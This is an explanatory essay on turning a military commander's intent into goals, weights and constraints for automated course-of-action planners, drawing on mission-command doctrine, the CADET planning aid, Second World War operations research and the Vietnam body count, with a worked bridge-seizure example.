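# Translating a Commander's Intent into a Mathematical Objective for an Automated Planner

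## What a commander's intent says and what a planner needs

A commander's intent is a short statement, usually one paragraph of a military order, of an operation's purpose, the force's main tasks and the conditions that should hold at the end. Armies rely on it so that subordinate officers can keep working towards the same result when the plan no longer fits the situation. An automated planner is a program that searches for, learns or writes a course of action, meaning one candidate plan for carrying out the mission. Many planners choose between plans by comparing numbers. The intent doesn't contain those numbers, so a person or another program has to derive them from it, and any mistake in deriving them carries over into the plan.

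### Mission command and the parts of an intent

The US Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the practice to Prussia. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena, reformers came to think that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did and should have the authority to act on what they saw. This idea led to *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission-type tactics", which became official in the German drill regulations of 1888. In its modern descendant, mission command, commanders state the aim and leave subordinates to choose how to reach it. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand and Canada all profess it. NATO has adopted it as its philosophy of command, though practice still differs a good deal between armies.

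An American example predates the doctrine. In April 1864 Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's army, get as far into enemy country as he could and damage the enemy's war resources, but said he would not lay down a plan of campaign. Sherman replied six days later with his own plan and restated the aim as he understood it, which included keeping Johnston too busy to send troops against anyone else.

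The current US definition requires the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state. In practice the US Army describes three components. The purpose is the reason for the operation, seen from the level of command above. Key tasks are the significant activities the whole force must perform, such as controlling a piece of terrain or having some effect on the enemy, and commanders attach a purpose to each one. The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist afterwards, which may cover the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian side. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* (2001) gives a fictional example. Its purpose is to restore the Blueland border. The method is to manoeuvre through gaps and attack two named armoured brigades and two artillery regiments. In the end state, the enemy group is beaten and the friendly force is on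 the border, ready to attack across it if ordered.

American orders have five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander’s Intent Defined* places the commander's own intent at the start of the execution paragraph, before the concept of operations (the description of how the units will fight together), and the higher commander's intent in the situation paragraph. During planning, the intent statement guides the staff as they develop courses of action. Once the operation starts, it sets the limits within which a subordinate may depart from orders.

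Armies disagree about what belongs in a commander's intent. The Australian Defence Force, as quoted by Hepworth and colleagues, asks for purpose, method and end state, the same format as in the Blueland example. "Method" means how the commander expects to win, which is looser than "key tasks". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) prescribes no format, but says that an intent usually gives the purpose and objectives, and that it should respect the law and include a clear statement on protecting civilians. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) sets minimum content for the first draft of an intent. This minimum is closer to what a programmer would ask for, and includes the conditions the commander wants to achieve, whether the main activities run together or in sequence, and which risks the commander accepts or refuses.

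Allies define some terms differently, so a program that reads orders from a coalition cannot assume that a heading always means the same thing. Germany attached a reservation to one edition of NATO's doctrine for land operations, holding that an end state is strategic by definition and that no operational end state exists. US Army commanders, however, routinely write end states for their own operations. Britain publishes NATO's top-level doctrine with national additions, which override NATO's wording where terms differ.

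In *Commander's Intent Redux*, Rolls, a Canadian infantry officer, argues for deleting the commander's intent paragraph from orders. He points out that Canadian doctrine had no such paragraph as late as 1991, but by 2007 required one that also covered acceptable risk and criteria for success. He thinks most of this repeats other parts of the order. He would instead write a mission statement with a clear purpose and attach a purpose to every subordinate's task. This may well be better for soldiers, but anyone extracting an objective from the text would have to use the whole order as input, because the intent would no longer be in one labelled place.

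### Why the statement is short

A commander's intent is deliberately brief. In the US Army's view, an intent longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, because soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it without the order in front of them. They may have to rely on it when the plan fails. When paratroopers dropped on Sicily in July 1943, ahead of the seaborne landing, winds of up to 40 knots blew them far from their drop zones and made the detailed plan useless. They still knew they were there to put a buffer between the enemy and the landing force, and small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby.

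Leaving the method open has the same justification, since a commander who prescribes the means depends on the forecast being right. The US Field Service Regulations of 1905 already advised commanders to stress the object and leave the means open wherever the situation might change before an order arrived.

Mission orders, which state results and leave the method to the subordinate, should also never repeat standing procedures or anything else the force commonly understands. The writer of an intent therefore omits most of what a reader with the same schooling would know. A program given only that paragraph lacks the knowledge a subordinate uses to interpret it.

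Trained readers also misread intent fairly often. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught behavioural science at West Point, had battalion commanders write orders and then gave their company commanders two surprises, one that blocked the company's task and one in which the company finished early. Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, reports that the battalion commanders accepted 17 of 32 responses as matching their intent. Six of those were poor matches, and Rolls cites the remaining 11. How long the two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant. The sample is small, but these were professionals reading their own commander's orders, and Holder reasonably concludes that an intent statement alone will not be enough for robots either.

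### What a planner is made of

A planner works on states and actions. A state describes the situation at one moment, as far as the program represents it, such as where each unit is, how much fuel it has and what time it is. An action changes the state, and the planner's model predicts the result, either as a single next state or as several possible ones with a probability for each. An objective function is a formula that gives each plan or outcome a score. Constraints are conditions that a plan must meet whatever its score. The planner looks for actions a₁, a₂, …, a_H that make J(s₀, s₁, …, s_H) as large as possible without breaking a constraint, where s₀ is the current state, J is the objective function and H is the time horizon, the point after which consequences stop counting.

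Suppose a supply convoy can take a short road, which takes three hours and carries a one-in-five chance of losing a truck, or a long road, which takes five hours and carries no such risk. If the objective is early arrival, the planner picks the short road. If a constraint also forbids any plan with more than a one-in-ten chance of a loss, it picks the long one. The constraint can instead be replaced with a penalty of *w* hours for a lost truck, where *w* is a weight, a number that sets how much one goal counts against another. The short road then has an average score of 3 + 0.2*w* hours and the long road a score of 5, so the planner picks the short road when *w* is below 10 and the long road when it is above 10. Only the objective and the constraint differ across the three cases. Someone has to decide whether a truck is worth more or less than ten hours, because more computing power cannot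 settle that question.

Search-based planners build plans from actions and compare them. Starting from the current state, the program tries each available action, uses the model to predict the result, and repeats the process from there. Ten options at each of twenty steps make 10²⁰ sequences, far too many to list, so practical programs abandon unpromising branches early or use mathematical bounds to rule out whole families of plans. The objective is usually separate from the search procedure, so a staff officer who dislikes the answer can change a weight and run the program again.

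Planners that learn from reward train before the operation, usually in a simulator. The program tries an action, receives a number, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to higher totals become more likely. After many runs, it has a policy, a rule that gives an action for any state. The reward function, which produces the numbers, is an objective function evaluated one step at a time. The designer normally fixes it before any commander has written the intent it should serve. If priorities change, the planner may need retraining, unless the designer made them an input to the policy.

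A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to follow instructions. It can turn an order and a description of the situation into a course of action in prose, without anyone having to supply a weight. Its training text also includes some of the background that soldiers share. However, there is no formula to inspect. A commander can ask the model how much casualties counted against speed, but the reply is also generated text and may not match what produced the plan.

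Hepworth and colleagues quote two official definitions of AI that differ in how they describe a system's objectives. The US Department of Defense describes a system that works to "human-defined objectives", while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development allows the objectives to be "explicit or implicit". Search and reward learning need explicit objectives. A language model can work from implicit ones, but the intent still has to be translated, and the translation is harder to see.

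### The translation problem

Take an intent for a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers, inside a brigade of several battalions:

"Seize the bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross; keep the battalion fit to continue."

The bridge sentence resembles real orders. In Rolls's example, one unit seizes two crossing points so that another can pass through and attack. A company commander would have little trouble acting on the bridge sentence. If the enemy blew up the bridge at midnight, she would start looking for another place to cross, because the brigade still has to get over the river. She would also know without being told that a bridge too damaged to carry the brigade's vehicles is no use, and that she may not shell the village beside it to save an hour.

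For a planner with a stated objective, someone has to supply a map:

(text, situation) → (goals, weights, constraints)

The text is the intent and the rest of the order. The situation is what is known about the ground, the enemy and the state of one's own force. Goals are conditions on future states, weights set how the goals trade off against each other, and constraints rule plans out. The situation has to be an input because the same sentence means different things for a fresh battalion and for one that has fought for a week. The outputs must all use variables in the planner's model. If the model has no variable for the load a bridge can bear, no choice of weights will make the planner account for it.

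A translation is right if the objective ranks plans the way the commander would rank them after studying each one. Only the ranking matters, so doubling every weight changes nothing. The trouble is that the text settles so little of it. Every sensible formula for the bridge sentence will put a cheap success above a costly failure. They part company over a plan that takes the bridge on time and ruins the battalion, compared with one that takes it late and intact, and the sentence does not settle that comparison. (Whether every intent admits such a formula at all is itself in dispute.)

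| What the text carries | What the planner requires |
|---|---|
| A reason: "so that the brigade can cross" | A variable for the thing wanted, and a model that links actions to it |
| Priorities in words, or only in the order of the clauses | Weights, or a strict ranking of goals |
| A condition that needs judgement: "fit to continue" | A threshold that a program can test |
| "By dawn" | A clock time, and a horizon for later consequences |
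| A phrase about acceptable risk, or silence | A limit on a probability, or a price on losses |
| Shared training, standing procedures and law, mostly unwritten | Explicit constraints |

Human staffs also have trouble with several of these rows. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US theatre commander issued an intent that led the planners of VII Corps, an army formation, to plan a direct attack to destroy Iraq's Republican Guard. During the attack, the commander ordered the corps to speed up, although it was already ahead of schedule. Scace (1996), in *The Operational Commander's Intent*, blames the intent statement for not expressing what the commander wanted. In a planner's terms, the statement conveyed the goal but not the weight on speed.

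Writing the priorities down seems to help people as well. Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed a particular course of action with statements that listed priorities for choosing one, such as risk and cost. According to Holder's summary of the 2007 experiment, explicit priorities improved shared interpretation and the ability to adapt. This is encouraging because a list of priorities is also much closer to a set of weights than a scheme of manoeuvre is.

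Real intent statements often leave out the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein collected statements from US Army units and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words. According to Rolls, only 19 per cent of them gave the purpose of the mission. Rolls puts the sample at 35 statements, while Holder puts it at 97. Klein lists seven things that subordinates need, all of which a translator would want: the purpose, a picture of the desired outcome, the steps, the rationale for the chosen course of action, the important decisions to come, the outcomes to avoid and the constraints.

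The unwritten background is the hardest to supply because nobody keeps a complete list of it. Holder doubts that a fixed list could exist, since what a robot has to know depends on its task and capabilities. Existing staff work partly covers some of the other rows. During mission analysis, NATO's planning staffs already write measurable criteria for success and record the limits on the commander's freedom of action, including international law and the caveats that individual nations place on their troops.

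## From the written intent to measurable quantities

In mission analysis, the first part of this work, staff officers take the order from higher headquarters and work out what their unit has to do, why, and within what limits. When a machine writes the plan, this step must also include turning words into variables.

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, argue that mission analysis needs more precision than any other phase of automated planning, because a mistake there makes a flawed course of action much more likely. They propose a design but report no trials, so they have no error rates to support this ranking. Their reasoning is still persuasive, because the later phases generate plans, wargame them against the enemy's likely plan and pick the best, all while taking the mission analysis as given. The proposed system would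 compare plans on probability of success, expected damage and reliability. These criteria stay the same whatever the commander wrote, so almost all of the intent has to be expressed in the definition of "success".

In one worked example, a unit has to secure an objective so that follow-on forces can manoeuvre. The example lists a river as a constraint and a neutralised enemy as the end state. A human staff would cope with both entries, but they might cause problems for a program. The river is part of the terrain, so it belongs in the planner's model of movement rather than among the constraints. If the unit neutralised every enemy in the area but cratered the only road, it would satisfy the end state while leaving the follow-on forces stuck.

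### Reading the order

The procedure starts by separating purpose from task. The Marine Corps Association reports that commanders often fill the intent with what to do and how to do it. It wants the reason stated because the reason usually still holds after the tasks have changed. In an order, phrases such as "so that" and "in order to" tend to mark a purpose. The translator should attach a purpose to every task and ask the commander about any task that has none. Goals should come from the purposes, because a planner whose goals come from the tasks will keep pursuing a task that no longer serves its purpose, such as capturing a bridge that the enemy has already destroyed.

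The next step is to list the tasks. Specified tasks are the ones the higher headquarters assigns in the order, so a careful reader can copy them out. Implied tasks are not in the order, but the unit must perform them to accomplish the specified ones, such as clearing a road to reach its objective. CADET, a planning aid whose development for the US Army began in 1996, used rules to derive many implied tasks. In *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations*, Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) give the example of an artillery battery that reveals its position by firing, so the plan must include moving it or silencing the enemy's guns. CADET also prompted the planner to bring supply units forward when combat units advanced too far from them. Such rules cover only the situations their designers anticipated.

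The translator then lists the limits. Some require an action, such as keeping a company in reserve, and others forbid one, such as firing into a village. Most are easy to turn into constraints. Accepted risk is harder, because a limit on risk needs both an event and a probability. "Accept risk on the left flank" may mean that the commander will tolerate a one-in-ten chance of an enemy company getting through, or only that he has nobody to put there. If the order doesn't mention risk, the translator should ask what level is acceptable instead of entering zero, because if the limit allows no chance of losing a soldier, the planner will keep the battalion in camp.

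Park and colleagues also include the intents of the two commanders above, so a brigade's analysis covers those of the division and the corps. They do so partly because the consequences of failure often appear only in the higher order. A battalion may have to take a bridge "by dawn", but the effect of an hour's delay depends on what the brigade has to do on the far side. A bridge taken at seven is nearly as good as one taken at six if the division wants the brigade across by evening, but it is of little use if the brigade has to block a road by half past six.

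The last step in reading the order is to write down what it leaves implicit. Holder draws on research that separates explicit intent, which includes orders and standing procedures, from implicit intent, the expectations and values that people pick up through experience. The less implicit intent two people share, the more they have to spell out. Gustavsson and colleagues, whose work Holder summarises, designed a machine-readable format for intent with a component for the commander's style, including his willingness to take risks and use force. Holder, writing in 2017, did not expect robots to use much implicit knowledge soon. He suggested coding the necessary part as rules, such as always giving priority to casualties, and warned that the preparation might take soldiers more work than the robot saved.

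In a 1999 study also covered in Holder's review, Builder and colleagues asked what a commander would have had to tell his subordinates before a battle for their later actions to fit his concept of it. A translator can reverse the question by describing a plan that obeys every word of the order but that the commander would reject. His reason for rejecting it is an unwritten goal or limit. A dozen such plans will not produce a complete list of these goals and limits, but they are quick to invent.

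### One verb, several objectives

Doctrinal verbs such as "defeat" can be less precise than they look. The Marine Corps Association advises commanders to explain what they mean by them. When CADET's designers tried to program these verbs, they found how much the words can leave unspecified.

An officer gives CADET a sketch and a short statement of a course of action. The program breaks each activity into smaller tasks, assigns units and times to them, and estimates losses, supplies and enemy reactions. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) explains that CADET then wargames the plan to see whether it is feasible. CADET's "bypass criterion" let a unit break off once it had worn the enemy down to a set level. This works if the purpose of the attack is to damage the enemy in front of the unit.

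Many attacks have a purpose other than inflicting losses. In an economy-of-force operation, a small unit makes a supporting attack so that most of the force can concentrate elsewhere. The small unit is generally too weak to defeat its opponent, and its job is to help the main attack succeed. If it inflicts losses of only 5 per cent but keeps the enemy's reserve in place for four hours, and the main attack breaks through in that time, it has done everything the commander wanted, even though it scores poorly on enemy losses.

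CADET's designers dealt with such differences by adding intent to the list of tasks. Artillery fire, for example, could serve to suppress, mask, defeat or destroy. They also added an "Attack to Attrit" for attacks that do not aim to remove the enemy completely. Choosing it changes how long the attack lasts, and therefore the losses CADET predicts for both sides. The designers noted that a planner may also need to keep friendly strength above some threshold, an objective that the verb "attack" doesn't convey.

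This solution is sensible but limited, because the intent is a label on a task and a person has to choose the right label. Ground and colleagues give no formula that links a supporting attack to the success of the main one. A planner would need such a link to find good supporting attacks on its own, perhaps a variable for the number of enemy units that reach the main attack in time to affect it.

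Verbs are ambiguous about time as well. If an officer tells CADET that two attacks should start together, he could mean that both units set off together, enter their areas together or open fire together. Users usually cared about the moment of first contact. CADET therefore gives each activity an "anchor point". "Seize" begins with the first movement inside the area the unit has to seize, while "close with and engage" begins with the first attack on a target unit. The designers expected officers from other armies to define these points differently, and argued that users needed to be able to change them in the field.

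"Watch that road" has a similar problem. Officers working with CADET usually planned drone flights as one or more separate missions, and few had thought through what continuous watch would require. Drones have to fly out, return and refuel, and they need maintenance, so a unit with only a few may not be able to keep one overhead all the time. A planner that counts drone flights will therefore accept plans that leave the road unwatched for hours.

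CADET did well in a comparison with human staffs. Nine serving officers graded detailed plans for five brigade-sized attacks without knowing how they were produced. CADET's plans, lightly edited by a retired officer, averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the staffs' plans averaged 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2. The staffs needed about 16 person-hours per plan, compared with 0.4 for CADET and its editor. However, both sides started from the same human course of action. The experiment therefore provides much evidence about filling in a plan but little about extracting the right goals from an intent, which a person had already done.

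### Measures of performance and measures of effectiveness

Once the translator has a list of goals, each goal needs a measurable quantity. American doctrine distinguishes between two kinds of measure. A measure of performance records whether the force carried out its task properly, such as the number of patrols it sent along a road. A measure of effectiveness records whether the situation is changing as the commander wants, such as the share of supply convoys that get through. A unit can double its patrols without changing the share of convoys that get through.

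The difference settled a long argument during the Second World War. Early in the war, aircraft seriously damaged many British merchant ships in the Mediterranean. The obvious answer was to give the ships anti-aircraft guns and crews, and some ships got them. But the guns were expensive and needed elsewhere, and a single gun with a barely trained crew had very little chance of hitting an aircraft. People argued for nearly a year about whether to keep arming the ships, with no apparent conclusion.

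Analysts then went through the records of ships with and without guns. They found that the defenders had shot down the attacking aircraft in only about 4 per cent of attacks, which seemed to show that the guns were not worth installing. They later decided that this was the wrong measure, because the guns were there to protect the ship, and instead compared ships that fired back with ships that had no gun or did not use one. In low-level attacks, pilots bombed much less accurately when guns were firing at them, and the ship was considerably more likely to escape. Dive-bombing attacks showed the same pattern. Gunfire cut a ship's chance of being sunk by more than half, which more than justified installing the guns.

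The records are not from a controlled trial. Some ships may have held their fire because the attack surprised them, and those ships would probably have fared worse with or without a gun. Still, the effect was large, and the drop in bombing accuracy explains how a gun that almost never hits an aircraft can save a ship. An automated planner that allocated guns to maximize the number of aircraft shot down would have removed them from merchant ships.

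A measure can also capture the right effect but leave out its cost. Early in the Atlantic campaign, ships tried anti-torpedo nets hung from booms at the side. The nets stopped about 85 per cent of Germany's electric torpedoes and 20 per cent of its air-propelled ones. U-boats carried the two types in a ratio of about 60 to 40, so the nets stopped 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 20 = 59 per cent overall. Because they covered only three-quarters of the ship, the protection came to about 44 per cent. That seemed to justify the nets, and some 600 ships were fitted with them. A later review found ten ships whose nets had been in use when a torpedo struck. The nets had saved the equivalent of three or four of these ships with their cargoes. Fitting all 600 ships had cost about twice what those ships and cargoes were worth, not counting maintenance or the fuel and time lost because the nets slowed the ships. The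 review recommended fitting no more.

A good measure of effectiveness lets the planner compare very different actions. In late 1942, a hundred Allied air patrols over the Bay of Biscay sank about half a U-boat on average and delayed others by about one U-boat-month in total. To compare this with escorting convoys, analysts converted both results into merchant ships saved. They valued a U-boat-month of delay at one ship and a sunk U-boat at six or eight ships, depending on the method. A hundred patrols were therefore worth between 0.5 × 6 + 1 = 4 and 0.5 × 8 + 1 = 5 ships. That was somewhat better than continuous escort and much better than bombing U-boat bases, but considerably worse than sending the aircraft to convoys under threat. The analysts treated such figures as one input to a decision, since a bomber that can attack a U-boat base may be unable to escort a convoy.

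Weiss (1966) observes that when a system has many uses, the analyst has to merge them into one consistent definition of purpose. Even the merchant ships' guns had a second use. They made the crews feel safer, a benefit that neither the count of aircraft nor the count of sunken ships includes.

### Measures at different levels of command

Operations research, the use of scientific methods to choose between courses of action, grew quickly after the Second World War, and some of its practitioners worried about how casually they chose their measures. Charles Hitch, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that analysts usually "solved" the problem of choosing a measure by assuming the first plausible payoff function that came to mind. In *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, he agreed with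 Koopman that the most common fallacies in the field were in the choice of criteria.

*Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (McKean, 1953) argues that nobody can calculate the total welfare of a country or the whole future profit of a firm under each policy, so analysts use something they can measure and hope that it moves in the same direction. Later writers called this a proxy measure, because it stands in for something the decision-maker wants but cannot measure directly. McKean illustrates a bad proxy with a joke about a motorcycle policeman chasing a speeding car. The policeman was gaining on the car when its driver suddenly accelerated to 120 miles an hour. Because the policeman judged his own speed by how fast the gap was closing, he concluded that his motorcycle had stopped and got off to see what was wrong.

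McKean defines suboptimisation as choosing among a fairly narrow list of options at a level below the top. It is unavoidable in a large organisation, because no headquarters can compare every option open to every subordinate. But a department can become more efficient by its own measure while the firm becomes less profitable. Similarly, a battalion that avoids a fight keeps its own losses low, but the enemy it avoided may then attack the battalion next door.

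McKean doesn't think science can remove the difficulty. Analysts consider only some of the alternatives and only some of the outside events that might upset the result, and their criterion is imperfect. He warns that some partial optimisations may do worse than flipping a coin. Hitch thought economics was the only discipline that had tried to work out how a measure at one level relates to a measure at the level above. *Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* followed him by applying the tools of economics to military allocation.

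Under mission command, the battalion still optimises its own results rather than the brigade's, but its commander knows the brigade's aim and can notice when a good result for the battalion would harm the brigade. A planner that receives only the battalion's measures cannot detect this conflict, so the translator has to include at least one of the brigade's measures or add a constraint that protects the brigade's aim.

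### The body count in Vietnam

The body count is the best-known military example of a bad measure. From 1965, American ground forces in South Vietnam fought a war without a front line, so they could not show progress on a map. Their commander, William Westmoreland, wanted to reach a "crossover point", at which the enemy would lose soldiers faster than it could replace them. Units reported the enemy dead after each engagement, and many officers believed their superiors judged them by the totals.

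A unit could raise its body count without helping to end the war. It could exaggerate, count dead civilians as fighters, or go where it expected to kill the most people and leave the villages unprotected. During Operation Speedy Express in the Mekong Delta, from late 1968 to mid-1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead but captured only 748 weapons. Critics concluded that many of the dead had been unarmed civilians. The division said it had captured few weapons because it had killed many of the enemy at night or from the air, when troops could not collect them. An internal Army inquiry later found a fairly solid case that there had been several thousand civilian casualties.

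Historians disagree about how much the body count explains. Lewis Sorley, in *A Better War* (1999), argues that Westmoreland waged a war of attrition with the body count as its measure of success, and that his successor, Creighton Abrams, changed the approach. Gregory Daddis, in *No Sure Victory* (2011), thinks this is too simple, and argues that headquarters collected a huge number of indicators, including ratings of each hamlet's security, but never worked out which ones reflected progress.

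They also disagree about accuracy. Guenter Lewy, in *America in Vietnam* (1978), suggested that about a third of the reported enemy dead may have been civilians. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put its side's military dead at 1.1 million, which some writers take as a sign that the American total was not wildly inflated. But the Vietnamese figure and the American total cover different periods, so the comparison is weak evidence.

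For a translator, the accuracy of the count matters less than what it measures. Even a perfect count of enemy dead would have measured attrition, which could bring victory only if North Vietnam ran out of soldiers or gave up. Its leaders controlled how many soldiers they sent and were willing to keep losing them. If Daddis is right, adding indicators would not have helped either, because someone still had to explain how each one related to the purpose of the war.

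### Measures for the bridge

The battalion's intent was "Seize the bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross; keep the battalion fit to continue." Applying the procedure to that sentence gives roughly the following.

| Part of the analysis | Bridge example | What to measure or test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The brigade can cross | Whether the bridge can carry the brigade's heaviest vehicle when the brigade arrives |
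| Specified task | Seize the bridge by dawn | Whether the battalion holds both ends at 06:00 |
| Condition for later tasks | "Fit to continue" | Share of the battalion's soldiers and vehicles ready for another task |
| Implied tasks | Remove demolition charges; inspect the bridge | Whether engineers have finished both |
| Limit | Do not shell the village | No fire inside a marked boundary |
| Higher commanders' intent | The brigade's task beyond the river | Cost of each hour's delay, from the brigade's order |

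Three of these will serve as the goals: bridge held by dawn, share of the battalion kept, and bridge usable. Each needs a precise definition. Soldiers can stand on a bridge while the enemy still covers it with machine-gun fire, so a reasonable definition of "held" is that the battalion has troops on both banks and no enemy can fire directly at the crossing. "Dawn" means 06:00, and the deadline applies to the end of the seizure. CADET's anchor point for "seize" marks the beginning, so using it would let a plan meet the deadline by getting one squad into the area at 05:59.

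The share of the battalion kept is a proxy for its readiness to continue. A battalion with 85 per cent of its soldiers left may be ready, or it may have lost nearly all of its engineers or radio operators. The planner also has to predict this share before the battle, and the accuracy of the prediction depends on its model of losses. CADET's designers began with a published set of equations, found that the results did not match users' expectations, and changed the equations and coefficients to fit the judgement of serving and retired officers. The changes made the estimates more acceptable to officers but did not necessarily make them more realistic.

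"Usable" is easier to define than the other two. Armies rate bridges and vehicles on a common load scale, so the bridge is usable if its rating is at least as high as that of the brigade's heaviest vehicle. Yet this is the measure a translator is most likely to forget. Suppose the planner compares two plans. In the first, artillery shells the defenders on the bridge, and the battalion takes it by 05:00 with 92 per cent of its strength left, but the damaged bridge can carry only light trucks. In the second, part of the battalion crosses upstream in boats so that it can attack from both banks, and it takes the bridge intact by 05:45 with 85 per cent left. Both plans meet the deadline and the first keeps more of the battalion, so a planner that measures only those two things selects the shelling, whatever the weights.

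One reason people might forget to measure the bridge's condition is that the sentence doesn't mention it. Reports of past operations may not help much, since attackers who need a bridge rarely shell it and the question seldom comes up. The other two measures also describe what happens to the battalion, whereas damage to the bridge becomes a problem only when the brigade's tanks arrive. This is another case of suboptimisation, because the battalion can meet all its own targets and still leave the brigade unable to cross.

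The translator can catch the omission by imagining every measure at its best possible value and looking for a way the purpose could still fail. If the battalion holds the bridge at 06:00 with no casualties but the bridge has collapsed, the brigade still cannot cross, so a measure is missing. Adding "usable" also makes some of the implied tasks worth doing. Without it, sending engineers to look for demolition charges would not improve a plan's score.

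"Usable" is a compromise, close enough to the purpose to matter and close enough to the battalion's own actions to predict. Counting the brigade's vehicles on the far bank would measure the purpose directly, but that number also depends on the brigade's traffic control, the enemy's artillery and the state of the roads, none of which the battalion controls. The planner would have to model them all, so its estimate would be rough.

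The translator can also run the check in reverse, by looking for ways to achieve the purpose with a measure at its worst. If the enemy destroys the bridge but a ford two kilometres south can take the brigade's tanks, the brigade can still cross, although the battalion scores nothing for the bridge. The translator can allow for this by replacing "the bridge" with "a crossing" in the measures for "held" and "usable", provided the planner's map includes the ford.

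## Choosing the mathematical form of the objective

The translator now has three measures for the bridge, but the planner still needs a rule for ranking plans that do well on one measure and badly on another. The same estimates can lead to an assault under one rule and to waiting under another. The table gives invented figures for three candidate plans.

| Plan | Chance of holding the bridge by dawn | Share of force kept | Chance the bridge is usable |
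|---|---|---|---|
| A: frontal assault | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B: attack from both banks | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| C: wait | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Waiting has some chance of success because the enemy might withdraw. To begin with, suppose the translator has forgotten the state of the bridge and uses only the first two measures.

### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each measure by a weight and adds the results:

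Score = *w* × (chance of holding) + (1 − *w*) × (share kept)

Plan A then scores 0.60 + 0.30*w*, plan B scores 0.85 − 0.10*w* and plan C, which is to wait, scores 1.00 − 0.90*w*. Plan A scores highest when *w* is above 0.625, plan B when *w* is between 0.1875 and 0.625, and plan C when *w* is below 0.1875.

Few commanders could say whether their *w* is above 0.625, but that threshold is equivalent to an exchange rate between casualties and the chance of success. Plan A has a 15-percentage-point better chance of holding the bridge than plan B but loses another 25 percentage points of the force. The two plans tie when one point of chance is worth 25/15, or about 1.7, points of force, which is ten soldiers in a battalion of 600. An officer can at least argue about whether a one-point better chance of holding the bridge is worth ten more casualties.

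A weight has meaning only in relation to the units of its measure. Suppose the staff sets *w* at 0.7, which favours A, and then someone records the force as a number of soldiers instead of a share. The plans keep 360, 510 and 600 soldiers, so their scores become roughly 109, 154 and 180, and the planner recommends waiting even though nobody's priorities have changed. If a measure is multiplied by 600, its weight must be divided by 600 to keep the same ranking.

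*ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) describes a program that uses a language model to turn plain-language requests into optimiser settings. In a demonstration, delivery plans cost between 5,000 and 101,000 euros and took between 30 and 50 minutes. When the user asked for an equal balance, the program gave cost and time a weight of 0.5 each, and the solver rescaled both measures to run from 0 to 1 before adding them. The solver chose a plan that cost 9,000 euros and took 36 minutes. Without the rescaling, a euro would have counted as much as a minute, and the solver would have used the same weights to choose a plan at about 5,000 euros and 39 minutes.

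If measures are rescaled from 0 to 1 using end points taken from the plans on the list, deleting a losing plan can change which plan wins. With A, B and C, the best plan on each measure gets 1 and the worst gets 0, so B gets 0.81 for holding the bridge and 0.625 for the force. At *w* = 0.7, B now beats A by 0.76 to 0.70. If the staff then deletes C, which was in last place, B becomes the worst remaining plan for holding the bridge and the best for keeping the force. Its score falls to 0.30 and A wins. It is safer to fix the end points before seeing any plans.

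### Constraints and penalties

A hard constraint takes one measure out of the trade-off. The planner maximises the share of force kept, subject to

chance of holding ≥ *c*

If *c* is 0.8, only plan A qualifies, and the planner recommends it even though it loses 40 per cent of the battalion. If *c* is 0.7, A and B both qualify, and the planner recommends B because it preserves more of the force. If *c* is 0.95, no plan qualifies and the planner returns nothing, but the commander at least learns that the requirement cannot be met.

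A constraint suits legal limits and anything else the commander would refuse to trade away. It works less well on estimates, because a small error can change whether a plan passes. If the staff's figure of 0.75 for plan B comes from 100 simulated battles, its standard error is about 0.04. With *c* at 0.78, a second batch of simulations could easily put B above the threshold. A plan also gets no credit for exceeding the threshold, so a 0.99 chance of holding the bridge counts the same on that measure as a 0.80 chance.

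A penalty lets the planner break the limit at a price:

Score = (share kept) − *λ* × (shortfall below *c*)

With *c* at 0.8, plan A has no shortfall and scores 0.60. Plan B scores 0.85 − 0.05*λ* and waiting scores 1.00 − 0.70*λ*. Waiting scores highest when *λ* is below about 0.23, B when it is between there and 5, and A when it is above 5. The penalty therefore selects the same plan as the constraint only when each point of shortfall in the chance counts for more than five points of the force. A staff officer might think a *λ* of 3 severe, but the planner would then choose B, which breaks the limit.

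*Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, argues against turning a non-negotiable requirement into a fixed trade-off merely because penalties are convenient. It accepts penalties for soft preferences and for proxies that have no clear threshold, where a hard limit would be too abrupt. This distinction also applies well to military planning. If shelling the village only incurs a penalty, the planner will shell it whenever the gain is large enough, so the prohibition should be a constraint. "Fit to continue" has no obvious cut-off, so a penalty that grows as the battalion shrinks may describe it better.

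The penalty can also multiply the score. *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022) describes a method that turns each violation into a factor between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weighted sum by it. A factor of 0 makes the score 0, so success elsewhere cannot make up for the violation, but it still can if the factor is 0.9.

### Strict ordering of goals

Under a strict (lexicographic) ordering, the planner compares plans on the most important goal and uses the next goal only to break ties, so no one has to choose weights. If holding the bridge comes first, the planner picks plan A, and if keeping the force comes first, it picks waiting. It never picks plan B, which many officers would probably choose, because B isn't the best on either measure.

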